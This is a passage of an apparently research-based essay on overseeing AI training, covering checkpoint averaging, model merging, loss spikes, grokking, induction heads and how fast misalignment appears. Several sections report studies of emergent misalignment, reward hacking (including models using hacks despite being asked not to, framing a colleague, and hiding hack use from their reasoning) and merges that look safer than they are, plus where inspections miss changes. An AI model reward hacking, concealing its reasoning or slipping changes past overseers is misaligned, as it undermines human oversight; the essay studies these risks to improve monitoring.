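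Inspecting only the averages would also be a mistake, because averaging weakens recent changes. Suppose a fault enters between the nineteenth and twentieth of 20 equally weighted checkpoints. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the average contains only 5% of that change. In the earlier example, a rise in a score from −5 to +5 turned near-certain refusal of a harmful request into near-certain compliance. The averaged model would score −4.5 and comply only 1.1% of the time. If training continues from the newest checkpoint, as it does in WSM, later averages will contain more and more of the fault. It makes sense to inspect the newest checkpoint for early warning, and the average because people will use it.

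### The valley picture

The usual explanation for why an average of several models can be better than any one of them comes from *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes the loss as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Moving downstream lowers the loss slowly and lastingly, while moving up either side raises it quickly. At a high learning rate, noisy gradients throw the model from one side to the other as it drifts downstream. Lowering the learning rate lets it settle towards the river, which is why the loss drops so fast at the end of training.

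Suppose a model at a signed distance z from the river has an extra loss of 50z². If one checkpoint is at z = 0.1 and a later one is at z = −0.1, each has an extra loss of 0.5, but their average is at z = 0 and has no extra loss. In any bowl-shaped region, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the mean of the checkpoints' losses, and it can be lower than the best checkpoint's loss when the checkpoints are off the river in different directions.

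The picture is a conjecture, but measurements match one of its predictions. Wen and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle when both checkpoints came from the constant-rate phase, and fell steadily from the earlier checkpoint to the later one when both came from the decay phase.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, found the same dip between raw checkpoints taken 500 steps apart. They then took a moving average of eight checkpoints, advancing one checkpoint at a time. Between neighbouring averages, the loss fell steadily with no dip. In models of 124 million to 2 billion weights, five consecutive averages also lay nearly on a straight line, with more than 94% of their variance in one direction, while the raw checkpoints were much more scattered.

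A random walk would look about as straight, as with RELEX's main direction. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, so five such averages of a random walk would have about 96% of their variance in one direction. The steady fall in loss is better evidence than straightness that moving along the line is useful.

For an overseer, the practical attraction of averages is that they separate drift from bouncing. When the window moves forward by one checkpoint, an equally weighted average of n checkpoints changes by

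$$\frac{\theta_{\text{newest}} - \theta_{\text{dropped}}}{n}$$

where the dropped checkpoint is the one that has just left the window. If the weights drift by a distance d between checkpoints, these two are nd apart and the average moves by the full d. A bounce of size z contributes only about z/n. Comparing successive averages should therefore show more clearly than comparing raw checkpoints whether a model is heading somewhere new.

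### Extra-Merge

Zhou and colleagues use the line to go beyond the last average, much as RELEX extrapolates RLVR runs. Their method, Extra-Merge, works like this:

1. Take the four most recent averages and find the single direction that accounts for most of the differences between them.
2. Measure how far the last average moved along that direction, and take a tenth of that distance as the step size.
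3. Starting from the last average, move one step at a time and measure the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) after each.
4. Stop as soon as the loss is higher than it was at the starting average, and keep the point with the lowest loss.

Ten steps cover about the same distance as the average moved over the last checkpoint interval. Extra-Merge lowered the loss further than averaging alone in all the models the researchers trained, including one trained with Muon. On the public Pythia model with 12 billion weights, mean accuracy on four benchmarks was 56.9% for the latest checkpoint, 57.1% for the average and 57.5% for Extra-Merge. The researchers used this benchmark mean to guide the search on Pythia, so choosing the best-scoring point may account for part of Extra-Merge's gain over the average.

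The stopping rule offers more protection than a fixed jump against damage to the model's general ability to predict text, but it does not test safety. The search would continue even if the model became more willing to help with something dangerous, as long as its loss on ordinary web pages kept falling. As with other jumps along a known line, an overseer could add its own checks at each step.

### Why two good models can average to a bad one

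The valley picture covers checkpoints that lie in the same valley. Models from separate runs may not. Researchers test this by measuring the loss along the straight line between two models, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, as α goes from 0 to 1. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define the barrier between the models as

$$\Delta L = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L(\theta(\alpha)) - \max\big(L(\theta_1),\, L(\theta_2)\big)$$

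If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that every blend of them performs at least about as well as the worse of the two.

A network with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how this can fail. Its task is to remove the minus sign from a number, and it computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, ax) + \max(0, bx)$$

With a = 1 and b = −1, the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so f(3) = 3 and f(−3) = 3. With a = −1 and b = 1, the units swap roles and every output is still correct. Averaging the two networks gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the output is 0 for every number. On the inputs 1 and −1, the squared error is 0 for both networks and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

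A layer with n units has n! possible orderings, and two networks trained from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different ones. Averaging the two networks' weights therefore mixes units that have unrelated functions.

Starting from the same pretrained model mostly avoids this, because the units already have jobs and fine-tuning seldom reassigns them. If two copies of the small network both start at a = 0.8 and b = −0.8, one might end at (1.0, −0.9) and the other at (0.9, −1.0). Their average, (0.95, −0.95), gives 2.85 for an input of 3, about as accurate as either parent is across positive and negative numbers. Models with a shared start also tend to be closer together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two fully trained models:

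$$L(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{C}{8}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$$

where C limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst-case damage to a quarter.

The barrier, like the average KL divergence, can be low even when the blended model's behavior changes on rare prompts. For example, the model may no longer refuse a harmful request.

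### Blending a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and blending some of the base model back in partly corrects this. With Gemma-3-12B, a blend that was 40% instruction-tuned scored 44.3% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned one. The blend's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.22, compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model.

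They also tested the blends on ToxiGen, a set of statements used to measure how models handle toxic language. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Instruction-tuned share | Following instructions | Hard math | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 80% | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
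| 90% | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 100% | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

Adding 10% of the base model lowered scores by less than a point on the first two tests but by 28 points on ToxiGen. Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score fell almost as much, from 82.8 to 58.1. A developer who tested only ability would have missed the drop. ToxiGen is only one benchmark and may be a crude one, since the Gemma score hardly changes between the base model and the 50% blend, perhaps because those models all give much the same answers. But a drop that large would be enough reason for an overseer to stop and investigate.

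Hu and colleagues argue that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public, but their own results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen blends scored below both parents on ToxiGen, and were 1 to 2.5 points below the base model. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where a lower score is better, all nine Gemma blends scored higher than both parents. The differences are small and could be noise, but they don't support the idea that a blend must score between its parents.

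### Merging a harm classifier with a refusal model

Both models in a merge can also be safety models. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. One learned to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two at equal strength with several methods, including DARE-TIES, which discards some of the fine-tuning changes at random before applying TIES.

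| Model | Harm level rated correctly | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to rate harm. Guessing among four levels would give about 25% accuracy, so the merged models probably often failed to give a rating.

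The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal model's vector was four to five times as long in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think this explains most of the collapse. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the DARE-TIES merge shifted away from refusal, rating 20.0% of harm levels correctly and refusing only 29.2% of harmful prompts. The plain average still rated only 10.5% of harm levels correctly, so unequal data can't fully explain the collapse.

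Inspecting the insides of the merged models might not have revealed the failure. Choudhary and colleagues identified which attention heads (units that move information between words) each model needed for its task. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the classifier had needed, but those heads no longer performed the classifier's task.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to build an overseer with little compute by merging models. A merged overseer might keep refusing harmful requests, and so look safe in ordinary use, even after losing the ability to tell how harmful something is.

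In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found a similar problem with activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. They asked the oracles to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. An oracle trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Two oracles, each trained on a single task, succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. If an overseer needs a skill that comes from learning several tasks together, it has to be trained on them together.

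### When a merge looks safer than it is

Zhou and Rodolà also merged models with known faults. They used LoRAs that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Models with these LoRAs give bad advice in the field the LoRA was trained on and also become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects.

Merging the medical LoRA with the financial one kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixture tested, but mixing it equally with a harmless LoRA kept 1% or less.

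At milder mixtures, merging reduced the broad misalignment more than the narrow fault. When a harmless LoRA made up 40% of a merge with the medical one on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained. An overseer that tested the merged model only with general questions could conclude that almost no fault was left. Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless LoRA to match the faulty one in size. Without that scaling, one strongly aligned LoRA removed both faults at a share of only 10%, so the risk applies to merges that only partly dilute the fault, not to every merge.

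All of these were LoRA merges. Whether averaging all the weights of two models has the same effect is an open question.

### Which earlier model should oversee a merge

A model merged from safe models is not necessarily safe, so it needs its own inspection and an overseer to carry it out.

For an average of checkpoints, the natural choice is the previous average, if it passed inspection. It shares most of its checkpoints with the new one and is usually more capable than a raw checkpoint of the same age. When a run is averaged only once, at the end, the best candidate is the latest raw checkpoint that people trust. Either should be close to the new average in ability, since averaging adds only a few benchmark points. A probe fitted to raw checkpoints is less certain to work on an average. Duan's tests included merged LoRAs, but each LoRA was merged into its own base model, which is different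 from averaging checkpoints. Refitting the probe on an earlier average would be a sensible precaution.

If the averaged model fails a test, the overseer can look for the checkpoints that caused the failure by leaving out the newest ones, averaging the rest and testing again. This works whenever the developer has kept the checkpoints, and the new average takes only seconds to compute, with no further training.

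A merge of separate models has no single predecessor, and weight distance doesn't help pick one. When two task vectors are at right angles, the midpoint between the parents is equally far from both parents and their common starting model, whatever the vectors' lengths. This is because the three models form a right-angled triangle, and the midpoint of its longest side is the same distance from every corner. Choudhary and colleagues' plain average was therefore about as far from the classifier as from the refusal model, yet it behaved almost entirely like the refusal model.

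If people have already inspected the common starting model, it is the strongest candidate for overseer, because each parent was made by changing it. But it may lack the skills to judge the merge. In that experiment, the starting model could hardly rate harm at all. The parents have those skills, and each can check whether the merge still does what that parent was trained to do. The classifier could have rated the same medical prompts as the merge, and their disagreement would have been obvious within a few dozen prompts.

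A clean audit of a parent model is much less useful. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merged model only when the other components share the behaviour in question, and developers usually merge models because they differ. A fault that comes from combining the parents' specialities may also show up in neither parent. Part of the inspection therefore has to use prompts that require both specialities at once, such as a medical request that the merged model should rate for harm and then either answer or refuse.

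## Abrupt changes during small-step training

A model can change a great deal within a few steps even when its developer trains with AdamW at a modest learning rate and avoids extrapolation, generated LoRAs and merging. Sometimes the steps become too long for the shape of the loss, and the loss shoots up. A model can also acquire an ability or a bad disposition in a short stretch of a long run without a spike in the loss. Researchers call this kind of quick change a phase transition, after physical events such as water freezing.

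### When a step is too long

Take a model with one weight θ and the loss

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$$

The best weight is 0, and λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η turns θ into

$$\theta - \eta\lambda\theta = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

Every step multiplies the weight by the same factor. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, the weight shrinks towards 0. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step jumps over the lowest point and lands further up the other side.

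With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. At a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, and a weight that starts at 1 shrinks to about 0.005 in 50 steps. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the same starting weight grows to about 117 in 50 steps, which makes the loss nearly 14,000 times its starting value. A small rise in curvature can turn a stable run into a diverging one, even if the data and the learning rate stay the same.

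A real model's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest of these curvatures, which researchers call the sharpness, sets the limit.

### The edge of stability

Keeping the sharpness well below 2/η would be safer, but sharpness tends to rise towards that threshold during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness of image classifiers that learned from all their data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, but training usually continued.

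Lowering the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness but may not restore the margin below it. According to *Self-Stabilization* (2022), the sharpness climbs to 2/η at any reasonable learning rate. Halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit from 20 to 40, but the sharpness can then climb to 40 as well.

Momentum also raises the limit. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit for Adam as

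$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where β₁ is the factor by which older gradients fade in Adam's running average. At the common value of 0.9, the limit is 19 times as high as without momentum. It applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight, so the ordinary sharpness can keep rising.

Language models train on small random batches, and batch size may affect stability. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a "stochastic" edge of stability, where using smaller batches can be enough to cause divergence in a simplified model of the loss. It is still an open question whether language models train at either edge, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) also examines it.

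Sharpness appears to rise in large runs. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) used a proxy for sharpness that takes less computation to measure, and applied it to the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. This proxy fell rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the stage that followed. A step size that was safe at one inspection may therefore be close to the limit at a later one, unless the learning rate has fallen enough.

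### Catapults and loss spikes

Training can continue at the edge without diverging because the swings change the curvature. Consider a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv. If the right answer is 0, the loss is ½(uv)², and the sharpness near a minimum is about u² + v². If u starts at 0.1 and v at 5, the sharpness starts at about 25, above the limit of 20 for a learning rate of 0.1.

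| Step | Loss | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 24.3 |
| 7 | 8.10 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 12.8 |
| 12 | 0.0004 | 12.7 |

The loss rises 65-fold in seven steps. But larger swings make each step shrink v more, and once the sharpness falls below 20, the steps are small enough for the valley again. If v starts at 6.5 instead, the sharpness is above 40, the swings increase it further, and the run never recovers.

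Researchers call the recovery a catapult because it throws the model out of a sharp valley and into a flatter one. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites studies showing that when this happens depends on the learning rate, the model's width, its starting weights and the warm-up. An overseer that inspected the two-weight model at steps 0 and 12 would see a low loss both times, even though the model's weight vector had shrunk by 29%. The output hardly changes in this example, but in a large model a violent swing could also disturb behaviour that the training data doesn't correct afterwards.

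Large runs have sudden rises in loss too. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) cites reports of them during the training of Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. The usual remedies include restarting from an earlier checkpoint, intervening by hand, clipping large gradients, and raising the learning rate slowly at the start and lowering it later. Hubinger's scheme also involves restarting after a failed inspection, so developers of large models already have some of the tools that an overseer would need.

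### A safe step for softmax outputs

Sao proposes a limit on step length that doesn't depend on sharpness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As the weights move in some direction, each logit rises or falls at its own rate. If Δ is the gap between the fastest-rising and fastest-falling logits, on whichever measured example has the widest gap, the limit is

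$$\frac{\pi}{\Delta}$$

If one logit rises by 6 per unit of distance and another falls by 4, then Δ is 10 and the safe distance is about 0.31.

The π arises because trainers and theorists usually approximate the loss with a polynomial to predict how a step will change it. When there are only two tokens, the loss contains log(1 + eˣ), where x is the gap between their logits. Starting from a gap of 0, a polynomial can approximate this expression to any accuracy while x stays between −π and π. Beyond that range, extra terms can make the approximation worse. The limit is π because 1 + eˣ equals zero at the complex number iπ, which is a distance of π from 0. Predictions based on the gradient and curvature are no longer reliable for a step past this limit, though such a step isn't always harmful.

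With this limit, the difference between any two logits on a measured example can change by at most about 3.14 in one step. A change of that size multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 23.

This measurement detects a danger that weight distance can miss. In the earlier example of a harmful request, a tiny step in the weights changed the model's score by 10, more than three times Sao's limit. But the measurement would detect that change only if the request were among the examples.

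Sao trained six small networks and then tested single steps of different lengths on each. No network lost its accuracy when the step was shorter than the limit, and most failures occurred at steps between one and ten times the limit. In another experiment, Sao multiplied the learning rate by 10,000 partway through training. A small transformer finished with a median accuracy of 31.8% under plain Adam, 38.7% with gradient clipping, and 95.3% when a controller kept each step within the limit.

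These are artificial shocks to small models. Sao timed the calculation on only one network, where it made each training step take 66% to 129% longer, depending on the method. The limit also gives no information about what a model learns through steps that stay within it.

### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The models soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later, they abruptly learned to solve the new ones too. Power and colleagues called this grokking. According to *ILDR* (2026), the jump can come thousands of steps after the training loss flattens, while the model's internal representations keep reorganizing.

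Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such a model in 2023. Truong (2026) recounts in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* that they found circuits that did the arithmetic with waves, and linked the jump in accuracy to when these circuits appeared. Their internal measurements showed progress before the test score did. So an overseer that only tested the model's answers would have seen a long plateau and then a jump, but could have seen the circuits forming if it had been able to read them.

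Similar curves can have different causes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) separates the effects of the starting weights, weight decay, the amount of data and other factors in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It proves when grokking occurs and derives formulas for the length of the plateau. In some conditions the model generalizes early, and in others it never reaches the required accuracy, so a flat test score doesn't show whether a jump is coming.

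Grokking may have little relevance to large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect generally weakens as datasets grow, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. For other kinds of data, researchers usually had to produce it artificially by starting with greatly enlarged weights.

### Induction heads

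The formation of induction heads is better evidence, because it happens in ordinary language models. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the head finds the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". It depends on a previous-token head, which records which token came before each one. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the sudden appearance of induction heads.

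Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both components in five series of Pythia checkpoints, using repeated random sequences. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models gained 0.02 nats per token from the repetition. At the next public checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, they gained 9.7 nats, which makes the correct token about 16,000 times as likely. The induction-head score rose from 0.02 to 0.93 between the same two checkpoints.

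The ability went from almost nothing at Pythia's step 512 checkpoint to nearly complete at its step 1,000 checkpoint. The change took at most 488 steps, and could have been much faster, since nobody published the weights in between.

The previous-token heads had already formed by step 512, and their score was about ten times its starting level. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo models, which had different designs and training data. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model couldn't yet copy repeated patterns at all.

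Abilities can also weaken during training. The smallest Pythia model's induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had trained on 67 billion tokens, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a later checkpoint can do everything an earlier one could.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps are partly due to the choice of metric. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with independent probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks like no progress, but it then reaches 60% when p rises to 0.95.

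An overseer can get earlier notice of an abrupt change by measuring something continuous, such as the probability of each correct token. But the danger itself may be all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack needs ten correct actions in a row, steady progress on each action still produces a rapid rise in successful attacks.

The argument doesn't explain the Pythia result, because Howe measured the gain from repetition in nats, with no pass mark. It doesn't explain grokking in modular arithmetic either, since the answer is a single token. It may explain part of some other grokking results. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studied SCAN, a task where a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of up to 13 symbols. Grokking counted as complete when the model got 98% of whole sequences right. If errors on different symbols are independent, that requires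 99.8% accuracy on each symbol of a 13-symbol sequence.

### Values that change within forty steps

Fine-tuning a model on bad data from a narrow domain can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as with the faulty LoRAs that Zhou and Rodolà merged. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked it more closely than most studies have. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Training took about 40 steps, and they saved about eight checkpoints. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each pair's completions of neutral sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

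Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between it and its twin stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By that step, the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint fell between steps 8 and 36.

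"Safe" here means the difference from the twin was not statistically significant, so a small change could have begun earlier. Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training progress, and no stopping point kept 90% of the task performance without misalignment. Bad medical advice is closer to what the alignment test measures, so learning to give it is harder to separate from becoming misaligned.

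*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell in most runs. But the loss fell quickly in some runs, so a change that looks smooth when plotted against the loss can still take only a few steps.

### A disputed turning point

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a very small change to a model, a rank-1 LoRA. A rank-1 LoRA is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it can change a layer's output in only one direction. They reported that the LoRA learned a misaligned direction within a narrow window of training, with a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned regimes. That would help an overseer, who could watch for the transition.

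Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same turn in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. At each step, they took the directions from the LoRA's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed the cosine similarity between them. A similarity of −1 means the LoRA is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has doubled back.

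The measure spiked near step 200 in the first phase but not in the later ones, and the spike didn't match the rise in harmful answers. The measure went up and down throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that no reproducible internal transition predicted misalignment. Their comparison with harmful answers is weak evidence, because the spike came from a rank-1 LoRA and the answers came from a model with a rank-32 LoRA. They also tested only one model. Still, a warning sign that appears in one phase and not the next is a poor basis for oversight.

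Rao and colleagues traced another apparent jump to the data. Training on just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the misaligned model, and further training on risky advice couldn't make it misaligned again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. An overseer who relied on the first result would have thought the model was permanently repaired.

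Their result doesn't rule out fast repairs in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5%.

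### Reward hacking and misalignment

Bad examples aren't the only cause. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models became broadly misaligned as they learned to reward hack in the environments it uses for its own reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights. The design has three stages:

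1. Teach the model about some reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that describe them.
2. Train it with reinforcement learning on programming problems whose checking program those hacks can fool.
3. Test it for misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations.

When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings. After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models did.

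Misalignment was much less consistent. The Olmo models trained on documents had average misalignment scores of 5.7% to 12.8% across several tests. In a test where the model could frame a colleague, the 7-billion-weight model did so 65% of the time with one random seed and 39% with another. But a control version that couldn't hack also became slightly more misaligned. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

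The open experiment provides little evidence about timing because Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. In the others, they tested only one checkpoint, from just after hacking had peaked, which can't show whether misalignment arose suddenly or at the same time as the hacking.

They also found that with a stronger KL penalty, which limits drift, the models more often used the hack without mentioning it in their reasoning. The penalty could therefore make a change harder for an overseer to notice.

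### How sudden is sudden?

If an overseer inspects the model every 1,000 steps, a change that takes 50 steps has a 95% chance of falling entirely between two inspections. An overseer that inspects every 5 steps would observe the same change about ten times while it is happening. The table shows this calculation for four changes in this section.

| Change | Steps | Chance that an inspection falls within it, at one per 1,000 steps | Inspections within it, at one per 5 steps |
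|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia learns to copy repeated patterns | At most 488 | At most 49% | Up to 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes misaligned | At most 35 | At most 3.5% | Up to 7 |
| GPT-4o returns to alignment on secure code | At most 35 | At most 3.5% | Up to 7 |
| The two-weight model goes through a catapult | 12 | 1.2% | 2 or 3 |

As far as anyone can tell, all but one of these changes took more than a single step, so Hubinger's binary search could have narrowed down when each occurred if someone had saved the checkpoints. The exception is Sao's artificial test, where one overlong step destroyed a network's accuracy.

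Step counts also depend on training settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on 128 examples per step, while GPT-4o's recovery used four per step. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model kept 97.7% of its performance at writing insecure code but lost 76.5% of the misalignment. In Xu's SCAN runs, grokking came after about 1,700 steps at the highest learning rate and about 115,000 at the lowest. An optimizer that speeds up learning could make a change that is now gradual happen within one oversight interval.

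### Did the warnings come in time?

Many measurements change before a jump, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they can predict one, because anyone who already knows when the jump happened can search for something that preceded it. A useful alarm has to follow a rule set in advance, go off early enough for people to act, and not go off when no jump is coming.

Howe applied these standards to induction heads. Thirty small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds learned to copy repeated patterns between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm triggered when the previous-token score reached 0.10, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared. Training loss ranked the runs as well as the previous-token score did, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

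Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It predicted the timing correctly in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. It also did not trigger on models that could never develop induction heads, either because they had only one layer or because their training text had no repetition.

Howe designed a language in which previous-token heads were useful for something other than induction, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where induction couldn't form. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

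The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict the ability at roughly step 5,950. This ratio worked better than adding a fixed number of steps, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between alarm and ability. The ratio's predictions were right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before.

Howe's grokking experiments were less successful. An alarm based on the size of the weights worked in ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero when Howe changed the training method. Another signal, which needed no labelled data, mainly detected Howe's intervention. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. Because a change in training method can make an alarm fail, one calibrated on AdamW runs would need fresh testing before anyone relied on it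 with Muon or a learned optimizer.

Xu's warning signal for grokking measures how much the order of training steps matters. Xu trains the model on batch A and then batch B, trains it again from the same starting weights in the reverse order, and measures how far apart the results are. A large gap means that the loss has become strongly curved. The signal crossed its alarm threshold before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 on SCAN. These results are more convincing because Xu had set the threshold in earlier work on modular arithmetic.

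The timing was less useful. In slow runs the alarm came 90% to 97% of the way ahead of the jump, or within the first tenth of training, which hardly narrows down when the jump will happen. For SCAN, Xu fitted the formula

$$\text{lead} = 0.149 \times t^{1.18}$$

where t is the step at which the model groks. For runs that grok after about 39,000 steps, this gives a lead longer than the whole run up to that point, so it can't be a reliable guide to slow runs.

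Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the most promising signal of a change in values. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it made GPT-4o misaligned. This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

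That is an early warning as the share of bad data rises. Each data mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment doesn't show how many training steps of warning an overseer would get during a single run. The researchers also found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned.

Developers can still miss serious problems before release. In an alignment assessment prompted by cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Such tests help find faults that people already know to look for. Howe's alarm is limited in a similar way. It works because researchers had already identified the component that forms before induction heads, and nobody has found such a component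 for most of the abilities that worry developers.

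## Timing oversight by measured change

An alarm like Howe's monitors one known component. A more general approach is to measure how much the whole model changes and inspect it after a set amount of change instead of a set number of steps. The overseer would frequently take a measurement that needs little compute, and fully inspect the model only when the measurement passed a threshold. With a faster optimizer, inspections would then happen sooner without anyone adjusting the schedule.

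Some large training runs are still audited on a calendar schedule. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across 147 environments, with an audit every one to three days. Each audit checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. If training became five times faster, the same schedule would allow about five times as much training between audits.

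### KL as a trigger

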